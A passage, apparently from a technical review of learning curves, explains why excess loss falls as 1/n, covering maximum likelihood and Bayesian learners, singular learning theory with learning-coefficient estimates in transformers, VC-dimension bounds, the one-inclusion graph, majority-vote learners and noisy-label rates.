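The expected value of $\nabla^2 f/f$ is the sum of $\nabla^2 f$ over all outcomes, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 at every $\theta$. The remaining terms give $J=I$. The matrix in the trace is therefore the $p\times p$ identity, and the excess log loss is $p/(2n)$. Errors in a steep direction raise the loss more, but the data also determine that direction more precisely. These two effects cancel, so every parameter adds $1/(2n)$ to the loss.

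For the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, the formula is exact at every sample size. The excess log loss of an estimate $\hat\mu$ is $(\hat\mu-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and the sample mean has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, so its expected excess loss is $1/(2n)$.

If the variance is also unknown, there are two parameters and the formula gives $1/n$. This is 0.1 at 10 readings and 0.01 at 100, while the exact expectations are 0.175 and 0.0105. With three readings or fewer, the expectation is infinite because the estimated variance can be extremely small. For a coin, the expectation is infinite at every sample size, because all $n$ flips could come up heads. Maximum likelihood would then give tails a probability of zero, and the log loss would be infinite when tails appeared. For a coin with a 60% chance of heads, the probability of such a sample at 100 flips is less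 than $10^{-22}$. Adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts makes the expectation finite and keeps the $1/(2n)$ rate.

### Test loss, training loss and random draws

Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, described the result as a universal law, because it does not depend on the structure of the model. Writing $H_0$ for the irreducible error, they proved that maximum likelihood has these expected losses for large $n$:

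$$\text{test loss}\approx H_0+\frac{p}{2n},\qquad \text{training loss}\approx H_0-\frac{p}{2n}.$$

On average, the training loss is below $H_0$ by the same amount that the test loss is above it. The expected training loss at $\theta^*$ is $H_0$, and the minimum training loss is $\tfrac12g^{\top}J^{-1}g$ lower than the training loss at $\theta^*$.

The gap between the two curves is $p/n$, so test loss can be estimated without test data. Hirotugu Akaike was the first to find this gap, according to Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024), and it is the basis of the Akaike information criterion for choosing between models. The estimate is noisy because the training loss varies from sample to sample by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is much larger than $p/n$ for large samples, as Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari point out in *Learning Curves, Model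 Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*. If one network is a special case of another, most of this variation is common to both and cancels in the comparison. It does not cancel between unrelated architectures, so the criterion is unreliable for comparing them.

Amari and Murata also analyzed Bayesian learners, which start from a prior distribution over parameters and update it to a posterior distribution as data arrive. The Gibbs algorithm predicts with a single random draw from the posterior. Viering and Loog report that its test loss is $H_0+p/n$ and its training loss is $H_0$. For a large sample, the posterior is roughly normal around $\hat\theta$, with the same spread that $\hat\theta$ has around $\theta^*$. The draw adds a second, independent error of the same size, which doubles the excess test loss and cancels the amount by which fitting lowers the training loss below $H_0$.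 Averaging the predictions of all posterior draws brings the excess test loss back to $p/(2n)$.

### When the model is wrong

If no parameter setting reproduces the true distribution, the floor rises to the loss of the closest setting, and $I$ and $J$ generally differ. The excess above the floor is still $\operatorname{tr}(IJ^{-1})/(2n)$, so the trace acts as an effective number of parameters. Murata and colleagues proved this for smooth losses in general, including squared error with a penalty on the parameters.

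Suppose a model fixes the variance of the readings at 1 and estimates only their mean, but their actual variance is $v$. The expected squared error of the sample mean is $v/n$, so the excess log loss is $v/(2n)$. The single parameter therefore counts as four parameters when $v=4$ and as a quarter of one when $v=1/4$. By the same measure, the single slope of the line fitted to $y=x^3$ counts as seven parameters.

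With a flat prior on the mean, Bayesian averaging predicts a normal distribution centred on the sample mean with variance $1+1/n$. Its expected excess log loss is $\tfrac12\log(1+1/n)$, or about $1/(2n)$, whatever $v$ is. Averaging therefore does better than the single best fit when the model understates the noise, and worse when the model overstates the noise.

### What the formula requires

The term $p/(2n)$ falls as $1/n$ only if the number of parameters $p$ stays fixed while the sample size $n$ grows. If a developer enlarges the model in proportion to the dataset, $p/(2n)$ stays constant.

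The sample must also be large relative to $p$. In regression with Gaussian inputs, the exact error exceeds the large-sample rule by a fraction of about $p/n$. In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues derived a correction of similar size for neural networks, a term in $1/n^2$ with a coefficient of order $p^2$. They tested the law on a parallel supercomputer by training a small network on up to 32,768 examples with noisy class labels. Another network of the same shape, with random weights, generated the labels, so a perfect solution existed.

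With 108 parameters, the excess test loss should approach $54/n$. Müller and colleagues measured $57/n$ above about 3,000 examples. Between roughly 500 and 3,000 examples, the loss fell faster than $1/n$, as the correction term predicts. Below about 400, the loss plotted against $1/n$ followed a much flatter line, with a slope of 24. They attribute this to hidden units that had not yet specialized, which left only part of the network in use. A network with 212 parameters needed more than 5,000 examples to reach the predicted regime. Both thresholds are around 25 examples per parameter, slightly above the 20 tokens per parameter at which a language model's excess loss would be 0.025 nats under the formula.

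The derivation also assumes that $\hat\theta$ is at the minimum of the training loss, but real training may stop elsewhere. When Müller and colleagues started the second network from random weights instead of the correct ones, it settled in worse minima at large sample sizes. The loss still fell with a slope of 56, but towards a higher limit. With a constant learning rate, the fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent also add an excess loss that more data does not reduce. Murata and colleagues estimated it at about a quarter of the learning rate times the total variance of the single-example gradients. In *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, Amari, Murata and colleagues found that for large samples, even perfectly timed early stopping improves the test loss only slightly.

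The predicted slope should be 49.5 rather than 54, so it agrees a little less closely with 57. Nine of the 108 parameters are redundant, because adding the same numbers to the incoming weights of all four output units leaves the network's probabilities unchanged.

### Singular models

Redundancy of this kind invalidates the derivation, because $J$ has no inverse when the loss is flat in some direction. A model is regular for a given data source if exactly one parameter setting minimizes the expected loss and the loss has positive curvature in every direction at that setting. Otherwise the model is singular. Neural networks are usually singular, and Watanabe notes that the rank of $J$ near a trained deep network is far smaller than the number of parameters.

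Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces curvature with volume. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the share of the prior that lies on settings with an excess loss below $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. In a regular model the region is an ellipsoid whose $p$ axes all scale with $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so its volume scales with $\varepsilon^{p/2}$ and $\lambda=p/2$. Flat directions make the region larger and $\lambda$ smaller.

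The link to learning curves runs through the total loss of a Bayesian learner that predicts $n$ examples one after another. After $n$ examples, the settings that remain plausible are roughly those with an excess loss below $1/n$, and their share of the prior is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The learner's total excess log loss is about the negative logarithm of that share, $\lambda\log n$. One further example adds the derivative of this total, so the expected excess loss is

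$$\frac{\lambda}{n},\qquad \lambda\le\frac p2 .$$

The upper limit on $\lambda$ holds if the prior is positive at the best settings. Jeffreys' prior, a common default in statistics, is zero at singular points and gives $\lambda\ge p/2$ instead.

*A Universal Theorem on Learning Curves* (1993) proves that the expected log loss of classifiers with error-free labels approaches $p/n$, twice the usual value, for any architecture. The volume argument also explains this result. When a sharp boundary is off by a small distance, the chance of an error is proportional to that distance, not its square, so the plausible region shrinks like $n^{-p}$ instead of $n^{-p/2}$.

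A regression with a product of two parameters shows how $\lambda$ can fall below $p/2$:

$$y=abx+\text{noise},$$

where the true product is zero. The excess loss is proportional to $a^2b^2$, so every point on either axis of the $(a,b)$ plane is a perfect solution, and the two lines of solutions cross at the origin. With $a$ and $b$ uniform between $-1$ and 1, and units in which the loss equals $a^2b^2$, the share of settings with $|ab|<\sqrt\varepsilon$ is

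$$V(\varepsilon)=\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\Big).$$

Hence $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have $\lambda=1$. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, about 5.6% of all settings have loss below $\varepsilon$, compared with 0.008% for the regular loss $a^2+b^2$. Because $\lambda=1/2$, the Bayesian excess loss is about $1/(2n)$, as for a model with one parameter. Maximum likelihood has the same rate here because the fitted product is the ordinary least-squares slope.

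In that example, a single coefficient could replace $ab$. The model $y=a\tanh(bx)+\text{noise}$ does not allow this, because $a$ sets the height of the curve and $b$ its steepness. If the true curve is not flat, the data determine both and $\lambda=1$. If the true curve is zero everywhere, the loss again behaves like $a^2b^2$ and $\lambda=1/2$. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) stresses that $\lambda$ depends on the data as much as on the model. Maximum likelihood gains less from this singularity because it also fits the steepness to the noise, which raises its excess loss above $1/(2n)$.

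A large model can contain many regions, each with its own best loss $L_k$ and coefficient $\lambda_k$. Watanabe shows that the posterior concentrates on the region with the smallest $nL_k+\lambda_k\log n$, so a Bayesian learner may jump from a simple solution to a more complex one as data accumulate. If the complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 nats and a $\lambda$ higher by 10, the jump comes at about 9,100 examples. A curve with many such jumps need not look like $1/n$, even if each segment does.

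The $\lambda/n$ result may not apply to language models. It requires the variation in log loss between examples to shrink along with the excess loss. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) notes that this holds if the model is regular or contains the true distribution, but can fail otherwise, and a transformer trained on human text probably meets neither condition. The theory is also asymptotic, although *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) has begun to extend it to finite samples.

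### Estimates of $\lambda$ in transformers

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large transformer, so researchers estimate a local version. They randomly perturb the trained parameters, favouring settings with low loss, and record the average rise in loss. The estimate is this average multiplied by the inverse temperature, a number that sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. In a regular bowl, each of the $p$ directions contributes one half, so the estimate is $p/2$.

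Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, made this estimate for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In all but the smallest models, it rose smoothly during training. They checked it against compression by rounding the parameters to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Over long stretches of training, the number of values a model needed rose almost linearly with the estimated $\lambda$. The estimates therefore carry information about how tightly the data constrain the parameters. Their absolute size is much less certain, since it depends on the sampling settings. Urdshals and colleagues used an inverse temperature of 30, while a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples corresponds to an inverse temperature of $n$. They cite a proof in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) that the inverse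 temperature controls how much detail of the loss landscape the estimate picks up.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more basic problem in the model with one billion parameters. The usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained solution. They instead computed the curvatures for each attention head and feed-forward block on a bracket-matching task, and counted the directions steep enough to matter at a given inverse temperature. The count never levelled off, and grew roughly as the 0.6 power of inverse temperature over the top hundredfold range, because the curvatures run from large to tiny without a gap.

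No single $\lambda$ therefore describes these components at the resolutions Ji and colleagues examined. If we treat the inverse temperature as $n$, a count that grows like $n^{0.6}$ gives an excess loss that falls like $n^{0.6}/n=n^{-0.4}$, much more slowly than the classical $n^{-1}$. This is only a rough extrapolation, because the researchers perturbed one component at a time in an already trained model and did not vary the amount of training data.

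## Classes of finite VC dimension with error-free labels

Without noise, $p$ independent examples are enough to determine a linear regression exactly. A noise-free yes-or-no label carries much less information, because it shows only which side of a boundary one point is on. Some uncertainty about the boundary remains at every sample size, and for many classes of classifiers the expected error falls as $1/n$ even though there is no noise to average out.

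This is the realizable setting, in which some classifier in the class labels every input correctly. Error means the misclassification rate on new inputs, which equals the excess error because the lowest possible error is zero.

### A threshold on a line

Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 above an unknown threshold $\theta$ and 0 below it. After $n$ examples, $\theta$ must lie between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest input labelled 1. The distance from $\theta$ down to the nearest example exceeds $t$ only if all $n$ examples fall outside the interval of length $t$ just below $\theta$, which has probability $(1-t)^n$, or about $e^{-nt}$. This distance therefore averages about $1/n$, and so does the distance up to the nearest example.

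Every threshold inside the gap fits the data perfectly, and its error is its distance from $\theta$.

| Where the learner puts the threshold | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of the gap | $1/(2n)$ |
| Random point in the gap | $2/(3n)$ |
| Always at the highest example labelled 0 (an edge rule) | $1/n$ |
| Whichever end of the gap is farther from $\theta$ (the worst choice) | $3/(2n)$ |

The midpoint misses $\theta$ by half the difference between the two distances, and that difference averages $1/n$. The worst choice misses by the larger of the two distances.

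The exponent is one for a different reason than in regression, where it comes from squaring an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. Here the estimate of $\theta$ is off by only about $1/n$, because one example close to $\theta$ rules out every candidate value beyond that example. The misclassification rate is proportional to this distance, so it also falls as $1/n$.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension $d$, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

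Thresholds can give a single point either label. With two points, no threshold gives 1 to the left one and 0 to the right one, so $d=1$. Intervals, which give 1 to points inside and 0 to points outside, shatter any two points. They never shatter three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so $d=2$. Half-planes shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so $d=3$. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them, and if the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. In $k$ dimensions, half-spaces have $d=k+1$, which equals their number of coefficients, including the intercept.

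The number of parameters is generally a poor guide to $d$. The rule "label 1 wherever $\sin(ax)$ is positive" has the single parameter $a$ but shatters sets of every size, so its $d$ is infinite. Hanneke (2015) notes in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* that some finite sample size can guarantee a given error for every input distribution if and only if $d$ is finite.

### A guarantee for every consistent classifier

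A consistent learner returns any classifier from the class that makes no training errors. A bad classifier may fit the sample by luck. One fixed classifier with error $\varepsilon$ fits all $n$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, but most classes contain infinitely many classifiers, so one cannot just add up these probabilities.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by using a second sample of $n$ examples that exists only in the proof. If a consistent classifier has a true error above $\varepsilon$, then at least half the time it makes $\varepsilon n/2$ or more mistakes on the second sample. So they only needed to bound the chance that some classifier makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least $\varepsilon n/2$ on the second.

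Pair up the examples, one from each sample, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member belongs to the first sample. All the examples come from the same source, so the coins do not change any probabilities. For a classifier with $k$ mistakes among the $2n$ points, the chance that all of them land in the second sample is at most $2^{-k}$. Two classifiers that agree on all $2n$ points count as one here, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of different labellings to

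$$\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{2n}{k}\le\Big(\frac{2en}{d}\Big)^{d}.$$

For $d=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, the sum is about $3\times10^{26}$, out of some $10^{602}$ conceivable labellings. The chance of a bad consistent classifier is therefore at most $2(2en/d)^d\,2^{-\varepsilon n/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the form that appears in Høgsgaard (2025), *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every consistent classifier has an error of at most

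$$\frac{2}{n}\Big(d\log_2\frac{2en}{d}+\log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\Big).$$

With $d=10$ and 95% confidence, the guarantee is an error of at most 19% at 1,000 examples and 0.33% at 100,000. A hundred times as much data lowers this bound by a factor of 59, for an average exponent of 0.89. The exponent slowly approaches one as $n$ grows.

### A lower bound for every learner

Suppose the class shatters $d$ points, of which $d-1$ have probability $1/n$ each and the last has the remaining probability. The correct labels of the $d-1$ rare points are chosen by fair coin tosses. For every outcome, some classifier in the class labels all the points correctly, so the problem is realizable.

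A rare point is missing from the sample with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about $1/e$. The sample contains no information about its label, so every learner gets it wrong half the time. The expected error is therefore about

$$(d-1)\times\frac1n\times\frac1e\times\frac12=\frac{d-1}{2en},$$

which for large $d$ is about $0.18\,d/n$. This is an average over the coin tosses, and at least one outcome of the tosses must be as bad as the average. For $d=1$ the formula gives zero, but two classifiers that agree on one point and differ on another already force an error of about $1/(2en)$.

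Points with probability $1/n$ add the most to the error, because more common points are seldom missing from the sample and rarer ones add less error when they are missing. The hard distribution therefore changes with $n$.

Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, reach the same rate by counting the bits a learner needs. If the rare points have a total probability of $4\varepsilon$, a learner with error $\varepsilon$ must know roughly three quarters of their labels, which takes on the order of $d$ bits. Each example has only a $4\varepsilon$ chance of containing a rare point, so the learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples. They also prove that examples in the form of quantum states would reduce this number by at most a constant factor.

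### Where the logarithm is real

The upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about $\log(n/d)$. A bound that covers every consistent learner needs this factor, as intervals show. Suppose the inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the correct label is 0 everywhere, so the true interval is empty. A consistent learner may return any interval that contains no examples. The $n$ examples divide $[0,1]$ into $n+1$ gaps with an average length of $1/(n+1)$, but the largest gap averages about $(\ln n+0.58)/n$. A learner that always returns the largest gap therefore has an expected error of about $7.5/n$ at 1,000 examples and $14.4/n$ at a million.

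A threshold learner cannot go this far wrong, because its mistakes always form a stretch that starts at $\theta$ and ends by the nearest example on that side. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, made this difference exact with a quantity called the star number. It is the largest number of points for which the class contains a classifier whose label on any one of them can be changed, without changing the others, by switching to another classifier in the class. Thresholds have a star number of two, since only the nearest point on either side can change alone. Intervals have an infinite star number, because switching from the empty interval to a tiny interval around any one of the points changes only that point's label. If the star number is finite, every consistent learner has a $1/n$ guarantee that holds for all distributions, and if it is infinite, the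 best guarantee that covers all consistent learners and all distributions is of order $(\log n)/n$.

Half-spaces in two or more dimensions also have an infinite star number, so this applies to many practical classifiers. But the criterion describes the worst-case distribution. When inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, Hanneke's analysis shows that every consistent learner achieves the $d/n$ rate for half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the distribution's centre.

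Choosing carefully among consistent classifiers can also reduce the error. For intervals, the smallest one containing all the examples labelled 1 has an error of order $d/n$. It errs only on the parts of the true interval that it does not yet cover, and these can only shrink as examples arrive. Hanneke proved the same bound for every class in which the overlap of two positive regions is also the positive region of some classifier in the class.

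For some classes, no method of choosing a classifier from the class works well. Suppose there are $r+1$ points and each classifier in the class labels exactly one of them 1, so that $d=1$. Suppose also that the point whose correct label is 1 never occurs as an input, while the other $r$ points are equally likely. The learner sees only 0s but must return a classifier that labels one unseen point 1. With $r=250$ and $n=1{,}000$ examples, about 4.5 of the possible inputs are missing by chance, and the learner cannot tell them apart from the point that never occurs. Averaged over which point never occurs, the learner's error is about $3/n$. With $r=100{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, it is about $8/n$.

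A learner that may return a function outside the class can predict 0 everywhere and make no mistakes. A learner that must return a member of the class is called proper. Høgsgaard reports a 2020 proof by Olivier Bousquet and colleagues that for some classes no proper learner can avoid the logarithm.

### Removing the logarithm by voting

The easiest way to get a classifier outside the class is to take the majority vote of several consistent classifiers. Suppose we train three of them on separate parts of the data, with $m=n/3$ examples each. The majority vote is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong.

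Let $\rho$ be the error of the first classifier. About $\rho m$ of the second classifier's examples fall in the region where the first is wrong, and the second classifier fits all of these. The general guarantee, applied inside this region, limits its error there to about $\frac{d}{\rho m}\log\frac{\rho m}{d}$. Multiplying by $\rho$ gives the probability that both are wrong:

$$\frac{d}{m}\log\frac{\rho m}{d}.$$

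If $\rho$ is about $\frac dm\log\frac md$, as for a single consistent classifier, an extra factor of about $\log\log\frac md$ remains. In 2015 Hans Simon repeated this argument with more voters and reduced the extra factor to a very slowly growing function of the sample size. Hanneke then removed it by replacing the first classifier with a majority vote whose error is already of order $d/m$, so that $\rho m/d$ and its logarithm are bounded by constants. The voters are trained on heavily overlapping subsets of the data, which are constructed recursively.

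This method needs about $n^{0.79}$ voters, or more than 50,000 for a million examples, each trained on two thirds of the data. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a textbook method Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, does just as well. Bagging trains each voter on a random resample of the data. By the formula in Høgsgaard, it needs about 315 voters for a million examples and 95% confidence. Høgsgaard's own learner trains each voter on only $550d$ examples, and for fixed $d$ its computing time can grow almost linearly with the sample size.

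A majority vote of three classifiers is enough to achieve the optimal error rate. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and others proved this for the expected error in 2024, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, extended the result to guarantees that hold with high probability.

Their proof explains in another way why voting works. Let $q(x)$ be the probability, over random training sets, that a consistent classifier mislabels the input $x$. The expected error of one classifier is the average of $q$, while two independent classifiers are both wrong with probability equal to the average of $q^2$. VC theory limits the share of inputs with $q$ above $a$ to about $\frac{d}{am}\log\frac ea$. If we ignore the factor $\log(e/a)$, inputs with $q$ between 1/2 and 1 may contribute about $d/m$ to the average of $q$, as may inputs with $q$ between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. There are roughly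 $\log_2(m/d)$ such bands, so the average of $q$ may reach about $\frac dm\log_2\frac md$. In the average of $q^2$, each band's contribution is multiplied by about its own $q$, which halves from one band to the next, so the total stays of order $d/m$.

The bound that Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved is

$$10^7\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The constant is so large that the older guarantee for a single consistent classifier is better until $n/d$ reaches about $2^{5{,}000{,}000}$. The theorem establishes the rate, but it gives no reason to expect that a vote among three classifiers will be more accurate than a single classifier trained on all of a real dataset.

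Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, used the double sample again to study how much information a learner's errors on all $2n$ points give about the coin flips used to select its training data. If the errors give little information, the learner cannot have overfitted much. For any consistent learner, the Sauer–Shelah count limits this information to about $d\log n$. Hanneke and Wang showed that it is only of order $d$ for a randomized vote among five good learners, each trained on a separate fifth of the data, which again gives an expected error of order $d/n$.

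### The one-inclusion graph

David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a learner whose expected error is at most $d/(n+1)$, with no hidden constant. Gao and Qian (2026), in *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses*, date this result to 1988.

The learner lists every labelling that the class can produce on the $n$ training inputs and the new input. These labellings are the vertices of a graph, and an edge joins any two that differ at exactly one point. The learner chooses a direction for every edge in advance, without using any of the observed labels. When one point's label is hidden, either one or two labellings on the list match the $n$ visible labels. If only one matches, it determines the hidden label. If two match, they are joined by an edge, and the learner predicts the hidden label from the labelling that the edge points to.

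Suppose one hides each of the $n+1$ labels in turn. The learner makes a mistake exactly when the arrow points away from the true labelling, so the number of mistakes equals the number of arrows that leave this vertex, its out-degree. The $n+1$ inputs come independently from one source, so the new input is equally likely to be any of them. If no vertex has more than $d$ outgoing arrows, then

$$\text{expected error}\le\frac{d}{n+1}.$$

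It remains to show that one can always draw the arrows this way. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches a proof by shifting, which goes through the points one at a time. At each point, it changes the label from 1 to 0 in every labelling on the list, unless the changed labelling is already there. It repeats this until no labelling changes. Shifting preserves the number of labellings, never reduces the number of edges and never raises the VC dimension.

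At the end, changing any 1 to a 0 always gives another labelling on the list. A labelling with $k$ ones therefore comes with all $2^k$ ways of switching some of them off, so the list shatters those $k$ points, and $k$ is at most $d$. Every edge runs from a labelling to one with a single 1 fewer, so each vertex has at most $d$ edges leading down, and the graph has at most $d$ edges per vertex. (Counting the labellings with at most $d$ ones also proves the Sauer–Shelah lemma.)

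The same limit holds for every subset of the original labellings. By Hall's marriage theorem, each edge can therefore be assigned to one of its ends so that no vertex receives more than $d$ edges. Each arrow starts at the end its edge is assigned to.

With thresholds, $n+1$ points allow $n+2$ labellings, which form a chain. If all the arrows point the same way along the chain, each vertex has at most one outgoing arrow. This gives the edge rule, whose error is at most $1/(n+1)$. The midpoint rule sets each arrow's direction by comparing distances. It can make two mistakes for some arrangements of the points, but with uniform inputs it averages half a mistake, which matches the $1/(2n)$ in the table.

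*Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) replaces the arrows with probabilities. On the threshold chain, the learner can give each end of every edge a probability of one half. Each vertex has at most two edges, so the total log loss over the $n+1$ hidden labels is at most $2\ln 2$, and the expected log loss is at most $1.39/(n+1)$. The $1/n$ rate for thresholds therefore holds for log loss as well as zero-one error.

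Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) state in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* that even the constant in $d/(n+1)$ is asymptotically the best possible. The true worst-case error is then about five times the simple lower bound of $d/(2en)$. The argument also works with more than two labels, and *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022) gives the bound $M/(n+1)$ for that case, where $M$ is the largest out-degree.

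### Out-degree and leverage

The last step is almost the same as the one that gave an average leverage of $p/(n+1)$ in linear regression. In that case, the influences of the $n+1$ points on their own fitted values add up to $p$, while in this one the mistakes on the $n+1$ hidden labels add up to at most $d$. Because the points are exchangeable, the new point's expected share of either total is $1/(n+1)$, so the probability of a mistake on it is at most $d/(n+1)$.

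Warmuth and Jürgen Forster carried the argument over to regression in 2002. Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, used a similar one for least squares with its predictions cut off at $\pm m$. If $h_j$ is the leverage of point $j$ among all $n+1$ points, then

$$\text{fitted value at }x_j=(1-h_j)\times(\text{prediction from the other }n\text{ points})+h_j\,y_j .$$

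At a point with low leverage, the prediction is nearly as good without that point's own response as with it. Adding up the differences gives an expected excess error of at most $8m^2p/(n+1)$ for every input distribution, as long as the average squared response is at most $m^2$ at every input. The cut-off makes the predictor nonlinear, which is necessary for a guarantee this general, because any learner that returns a linear function has an expected excess error of order $m^2$ for some distribution. Proper learners therefore do even worse here than in classification.

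However, an outgoing arrow is already a mistake, while the leverages add up to $p$ whatever the responses are and lead to wrong predictions only when there is noise. The $1/n$ error in regression is noise that has not yet averaged out, while in the realizable setting it comes from parts of the input space that the sample has not reached. In regression, the error is also not linear in the leverage, and by Mourtada's formula the expected error can be infinite even when the average leverage is small. Outgoing arrows count mistakes directly, so $d/(n+1)$ holds at every sample size.

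The inputs alone also determine leverage, whereas we have to choose the direction of each arrow. In a class where each classifier assigns the label 1 to at most one point, the all-zero labelling has an edge for each of the $n+1$ points, and a poor choice could point all the arrows away from it.

### Average error and unlucky samples

A learner's average error can be small even if its error is large on a few training samples. Aden-Ali and colleagues took the class whose classifiers label at most one point 1, with $2n$ equally likely inputs and a correct label of 0 everywhere. They drew arrows that respect the limit on out-degree but concentrate the mistakes on a few training samples. In a simplified version where no input occurs twice, about one sample in $2n+1$ leads the learner to predict 1 on every unseen input, so it is wrong half the time. With 1,000 examples, this happens for about one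 sample in 2,000.

This refuted Warmuth's 2004 conjecture that the one-inclusion learner always has the best possible high-probability guarantee. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) also uses voting, and obtains the best rate by combining the votes of one-inclusion predictors trained on growing portions of the data.

The regression version fails more often. Mourtada and colleagues give a distribution where truncated least squares has an excess error of at least $m^2/10$ in about 2% of large samples. The average excess error stays of order $p/n$ only because the truncated fit is not linear, so on other samples it can beat the best linear predictor and have negative excess error.

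Both averages depend on exchangeability. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary that sees $n$ ordinary examples and adds others of its choice, all correctly labeled. For one class with $d=1$, adding $n$ such examples raises the expected error of the one-inclusion learner to 1/4. The error of bagging and three-way votes increases less, but a constant number of added examples can bring back the logarithmic factor. Consistent classifiers keep their usual guarantee of order $\frac dn\log\frac nd$, because any classifier that fits the enlarged sample also fits the original $n$ examples.

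If the adversary must choose its examples without seeing the others, the one-inclusion learner keeps its bound of $d/(n+1)$. Larsen and colleagues point out that practitioners often select training data after a preliminary analysis, which can break exchangeability in much the same way. For such data, it may be reasonable to accept the extra logarithm in exchange for a guarantee that still holds.

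### Correct labels from a rule outside the class

Correct labels alone do not guarantee the $1/n$ rate, because the correct rule may lie outside the class. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, comparing the learner with the best classifier in the class. The rate depends on the diameter $K$, the largest number of inputs on which two classifiers in the class disagree.

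If $K$ is finite, the learner can memorize the labels it has seen, and the excess error falls as $1/n$ up to logarithmic factors. At a fixed confidence level, the constant is of order $K^{1/3}d^{2/3}$ for the hardest classes. If $K$ is infinite, as it is for thresholds on a line, an earlier result by Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner rules out any guarantee better than order $1/\sqrt n$. Classifiers in the class can then disagree on an unlimited number of inputs. Memorized labels cover almost none of these inputs, so the learner cannot distinguish a sufficiently irregular rule from labels chosen by coin toss.

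## Noisy labels and the slower one-over-square-root rate

When labels are error-free, one example close to a threshold rules out every candidate threshold beyond it. If labels may be wrong, a single example can't rule out any candidate, so the learner has to compare how many labels each candidate gets right. In the agnostic setting, labels may be noisy and the class may contain no perfect classifier. The worst-case excess error for a class of VC dimension $d$ is then of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of $d/n$. With $d=10$ and 100,000 examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.01 and $d/n$ is 0.0001.

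### Which way a coin leans

Suppose there is only one possible input, and its label is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability either $1/2+g$ or $1/2-g$. The learner must predict the label. The better prediction is wrong with probability $1/2-g$ and the worse one with probability $1/2+g$, so the worse one has an excess error of $2g$.

In $n$ flips, the number of 1s has an expected value of $n/2\pm gn$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt n/2$. If $g$ is well below $1/\sqrt n$, the two possibilities differ by less than the random variation, and the flips say little about the sign. When both signs are equally likely, no strategy beats betting on the majority. For small $g$ the majority is wrong with probability about $\Phi(-2g\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so the expected excess error is

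$$2g\,\Phi(-2g\sqrt n).$$

With 10,000 flips this gives the following values.

| Lean $g$ | Cost of a wrong bet | Chance of a wrong bet | Expected excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 46% | 0.0005 |
| 0.0038 | 0.0076 | 22% | 0.0017 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.3% | 0.0005 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.003% | 0.000001 |

The expected excess error is largest when $2g\sqrt n$ is about 0.75, where it equals $0.17/\sqrt n$. The lean $g$ that maximizes the error therefore shrinks as the sample grows.

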